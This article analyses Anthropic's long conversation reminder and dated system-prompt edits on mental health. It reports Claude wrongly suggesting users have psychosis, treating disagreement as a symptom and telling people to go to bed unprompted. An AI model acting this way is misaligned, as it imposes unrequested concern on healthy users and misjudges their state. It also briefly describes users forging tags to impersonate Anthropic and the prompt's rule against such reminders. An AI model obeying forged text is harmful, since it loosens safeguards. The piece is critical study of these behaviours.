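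Anthropic has acknowledged one kind of misplaced concern, Claude's habit of telling people to go to bed. This is a much milder mistake than suggesting that they have psychosis. Noqta, a technology site, reports that Claude sometimes did this at 8:30 in the morning, and quotes Anthropic's Sam McAllister calling it "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. Noqta blames the reminder in part but offers no direct evidence. An expert quoted by Fortune suggested instead that a nearly full context window might prompt Claude to end the conversation.

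Even a good detector can be expected to raise false alarms, as an example with invented error rates shows. Suppose that 100,000 people use a chatbot and that 0.07% of them show signs of psychosis or mania, as in OpenAI's estimate. A detector catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The second and third rows repeat the calculation for groups in which such signs are more common.

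| Share showing signs | People showing signs | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 70 | 63 | 999 | 6% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |

The detector is equally accurate in each row. In the first row, it wrongly flags about 16 people for every person it flags correctly, because healthy people far outnumber the rest. For even half of its flags there to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one healthy person in 1,600.

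Repeating the reminder could make this worse, because Claude has another chance to misjudge the user each time it appears. If the 1% risk applied separately to each of 50 messages, about 39% of healthy users would get at least one false alarm. The real figure would be lower, because Claude's judgements of the same person are not independent, but it could still be well above 1%.

Much therefore depends on how common delusions and mania are in chats long enough to trigger the reminder, and nobody has published that number. It is probably higher than the figure for all users. Brooks's conversation ran to more than a million words, and people in a manic state may sleep little and write for hours. But long chats also come from programmers, novelists and students, who could easily outnumber people with delusions or mania. Time spent may also not be a very good sign of trouble. Anthropic's *Wellbeing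 and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

The counts also don't show how much harm each mistake does. If Claude only asks whether someone has slept, 999 unnecessary questions may be acceptable to reach 63 people who need help. Telling those 999 people that they may be losing touch with reality would do much more harm. Doctors usually follow a positive screening result with a better test before they tell a patient what they suspect. Claude has no second test, and the user reads its suspicion straight away, which is a good reason for Claude to start with a question.

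Anthropic could measure the reminder's effect by counting how often Claude raised a mental health concern in long chats with and without it. The company has already used similar methods to analyse 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude misled people. Clinicians could then review a sample to judge which concerns were unwarranted, although the disagreement over Brooks suggests that they would not always agree.

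## How Anthropic changed the instructions

Anthropic rewrote the mental health passage in Claude's system prompt on 19 November 2025, ten weeks after Mary Vale's post. Over the next year, it added limits to the system prompt on what Claude may say about a user's state of mind. These edits don't show whether Anthropic also changed the reminder, which is a separate text that it doesn't publish.

### The rewrite of November 2025

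Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) contains six dated versions of the prompt for a single model, so differences between them are not due to a change of model. The first version, from 15 October 2025, kept the reminder's passage on mania and psychosis nearly unchanged. The second, five weeks later, changed the passage in four places.

| 15 October 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
|---|---|
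| Signs that someone "may unknowingly be experiencing" symptoms | Signs that someone "is unknowingly experiencing" symptoms |
| Claude shares its concerns explicitly and openly, without sugar-coating them or being infantilizing | Claude shares its concerns openly |
| Claude watches for "escalating detachment from reality" | Claude watches for "any mental health issues that might only become clear" later |
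| – | Reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as detachment from reality |

The change from "may be" to "is" raises the threshold, perhaps only slightly, since Claude is still judging from signs. The rule about disagreement is more useful because it addresses a particular mistake. If Claude treats a user's rejection of its criticism of a theory as a further symptom, the user has no way to argue back. But the rule doesn't cover fiction, religious language or affection for a persona, so it would have done little to help Vale.

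Anthropic made the wording milder but still had Claude watch users for signs of trouble. It replaced the line about escalating detachment from reality with one that covers every kind of mental health problem and adds concern for the person's physical wellbeing.

The November version also told Claude to be kind and to avoid "negative or condescending assumptions" about users' abilities and judgment. Claude could still push back, but constructively and with empathy. But the same edit removed October's request for a warm tone in emotional conversations. The first prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, dated 24 November, includes both the new mental health passage and a statement that Claude "uses a warm tone". Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) reproduces the prompt in English under Spanish headings.

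The Opus 4.5 prompt was also more cautious about suicide and self-harm. When someone asks about either for research or general information, Claude should end its answer by noting that the topic is sensitive and offering to help find support if the person is struggling. None of the Haiku prompts had this instruction until October 2026. Many healthy people will read an offer of help they don't need, but the offer is conditional, so Claude isn't telling anyone that they are ill.

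Willison (2025) reported on 24 November that Anthropic had added the same sentences about rude users to the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts on 19 November, and the Haiku prompt does contain them. Sonnet 4.5 probably got the new mental health passage at the same time, but his note covers only the lines about rudeness.

### From January to November 2026

On 18 January 2026, Anthropic added the long conversation reminder to a list of reminders that Claude might receive, alongside those on images, hacking, ethics and copyright. Anthropic now stated in the prompt that the reminder "exists to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations". This changed little, because Anthropic had already given forgetfulness as the reason in the earlier notice.

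In November, Anthropic made an addition that probably matters more. It warned Claude that users can put text inside tags and pretend that it comes from the company, and promised never to send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions. The promise protects against forged permissions, but it also means that if a genuine reminder changes Claude's restrictions, it tightens them.

In January, Anthropic also added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 prompt that tells Claude to own its mistakes without "excessive apology" or surrender. Under this instruction, Claude could have apologized to Vale for handling her badly without also dropping a concern that might have been reasonable.

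The mental health passage was still unchanged in Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026. Codependent AI quotes it from a leaked prompt for the previous model, Opus 4.6, and calls it "reasonable in principle" but devastating when Claude applies it without context. The article argues that Claude can't tell a person who is dissociating from one who is using the private symbolic language of an established relationship, unless something in the conversation explains the difference. This is a fair criticism of the November text, which gives no guidance on that distinction.

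By 24 July 2026, Anthropic had gone further. Its *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) says that Claude is not a licensed psychiatrist and cannot diagnose anyone, though it can suggest seeing a doctor. Claude may validate a person's emotions without validating false beliefs. When it raises a concern about someone's mental health, it should be kind and avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation or its prior behavior".

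The instruction against auditing should spare users from having their own messages read back to them as evidence. But the safer models in the test with Lee often admitted their earlier mistakes, and the instruction may make that harder by discouraging a model from discussing its prior behaviour.

In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude to assume that the person is "a capable adult". This sentence comes right after one about users who may be minors, so it is at least partly about age, though it also sounds like a direct reply to the critics.

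The most detailed limits are in the Haiku 4.5 prompt of 7 October 2026. Anthropic told Claude to avoid claims about anyone's mental state or motivation, because it knows only what the person has shared and can't check it. Anthropic also told Claude not to psychoanalyse people unless they ask. Claude was not to name a condition that the person hasn't mentioned, because doing so is "a diagnostic claim even when phrased conversationally". Vale had made nearly the same point thirteen months earlier.

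The prompt still contains the passage on mania and psychosis, so Claude has to express concern about a possible illness without making claims about the person's mental state. The prompt suggests that Claude describe what the person is going through and recommend a professional, without using a clinical label. For example, Claude could say that three nights without sleep is worrying and that the person should tell a doctor. If someone reports no such problem but has a grand theory, Claude can criticise the theory, but it's hard to see how it could voice any further concern without making a claim about the person's mind.

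The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), keeps July's rules and adds that Claude generally shouldn't quote or paraphrase users' messages back to them, since this can seem rude. It also restores an Opus 4.5 instruction, left out in July, that Claude should state its concern directly if it suspects a mental health crisis, instead of asking "safety assessment questions". That may be sensible in an emergency, but it would be a poor rule for doubtful cases, where asking a question is the easiest way for Claude to find out that its suspicion is wrong.

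Both the Haiku and Opus prompts from 9 November still list the long conversation reminder. By then, Anthropic's newest models included Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, whose instructions may differ from those of these older models.

### Did the complaints cause the edits?

The edits address the first complaint, about suggestions of illness, most fully, through the rule on disagreement, the ban on diagnosis and the limits on psychoanalysing. The requests for warmth and kindness address the second, about coldness. Willison also tracked a related change in the Fable models. According to a summary his software generated with an OpenAI model, Fable 5.1's prompt dropped several of Fable 5's rules against encouraging dependency, including one against inviting people to continue the conversation.

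Only the July instruction not to audit the conversation addresses the complaint that chats kept turning to the reminder itself, and it applies only when Claude raises a mental health concern. Anthropic did little for the people who felt watched. The published prompts show that the reminder exists, but they don't include its text or tell Claude to mention it to users.

Anthropic may have been responding to its critics, but the evidence doesn't settle it. The best evidence is the rule on disagreement, which is so specific that somebody at the company had probably seen or foreseen Claude making that mistake. They could have learned of it from the complaints, from feedback sent through the app or from internal testing. About two weeks after the edit, Askell gave an interview on whether the prompt pathologizes normal behaviour, so the question was certainly under discussion around that time.

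The timing of the change is weaker evidence than it seems that complaints prompted it. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 with the old mental health passage after the complaints had begun. It later changed the passage while rewriting much of the prompt, including the rules on malicious code and the use of lists. The company's testers had also found that Haiku 4.5's pushback could feel excessive, which would have been reason enough to soften the instructions even without a petition.

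The ban on diagnosis may have another origin. The same Opus 5 prompt has Claude point out that it isn't a lawyer or a financial adviser, and "not a licensed psychiatrist" looks like the same kind of disclaimer. Lawyers or clinicians could have advised Anthropic to add it. Anthropic publishes the prompts with dates but no reasons for the changes, so their sequence shows only that users' complaints may have contributed.

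### The reminder's own text

In its April 2026 article, Codependent AI says that Anthropic toned the reminder down significantly after the petition pressure of late 2025. It attributes this to public reporting and "the AI consciousness research community", and quotes an unnamed source as saying the reminder now "kicks in in a much gentler form" if certain words are used. The article doesn't quote Anthropic or any later version of the reminder.

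The claim is plausible, though. If the reminder exists to help Claude remember its instructions, it should match them, and Anthropic softened those instructions in November. An unchanged reminder would still have contained the instruction to watch for escalating detachment from reality, in wording that Anthropic had just removed from the system prompt.

Anthropic may not have updated the reminder and the prompt together. The first Sonnet 4.5 prompt no longer contained the passage on criticising theories, but Fitzgerald was still quoting that passage from the reminder, probably in late October. If he was using Sonnet 4.5, the reminder was at least a month behind the prompt. A dated copy of the reminder from 2026 would show whether it still contained the ban on praise, the paragraph on theories and the old wording about detachment.

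The article reports that the reminder still arrives constantly in its two authors' long sessions but has little effect. It attributes the weak effect to a document that Claude reads at the start of each session, which explains who the persona is, what the relationship involves and what Vale has agreed to. A gentler reminder would also have little effect, so this account doesn't show which of the two explanations is right either.

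The document could well work, since Anthropic tells Claude to ignore the reminder when it isn't relevant, and Claude could conclude from the document that it isn't. That is useful for someone who is well, but a person in the middle of a delusion could write an equally confident document, and Claude would have no independent way to tell which of them was right.

According to the article, many people began to receive reminders again in the spring of 2026, around the time that Anthropic updated its usage policy and its page on safeguard warnings. The article also argues that any system that reacts to words without regard to context will produce false positives. This argument doesn't distinguish between a reminder appearing and Claude acting on it. A reminder in a healthy person's chat does no harm if Claude reads it and carries on. It becomes a false positive only when Claude raises a concern,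 and the wording of the reminder and the system prompt can affect how often that happens.

### Telling people to go to sleep

The complaints about bedtime advice, which Fortune covered in May 2026, show how easily people can blame the reminder for something it didn't cause. Noqta quotes Claude telling users to "get some rest" and "sleep — for real this time". It says the habit "appears rooted" in the system prompt's wellbeing section and a reminder that repeats wellbeing instructions once a chat passes a certain length.

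This has some merit, because since November 2025 the prompts had instructed Claude to look after people's physical wellbeing throughout a conversation, and a model could take that as a reason to tell them to go to bed. But the wellbeing sections of the Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 prompts don't mention sleep, and neither does the 2025 copy of the reminder.

Noqta's own examples are also evidence against the reminder being the cause. In some cases the advice came after a brief afternoon coding session, which should have been too short to trigger anything that depends on length. McAllister called the behavior a "character tic" and hoped it would be fixed in future models, which suggests a habit learned in training. If Anthropic had traced the problem to a paragraph of added text, it could have edited the paragraph without waiting for a new model. McAllister may not have known the cause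 either, though.

One test would be whether Claude also tells people to go to sleep when they use it through Anthropic's API, without the app's system prompt or reminder. If it does, neither text is needed to produce the habit.

Even harmless advice of this kind can annoy people, because Claude guesses at their needs from a transcript and is often wrong. Break reminders and quiet hours that users set for themselves avoid this problem. The user has already decided when to stop, so a message at that hour implies nothing about their health or judgment.
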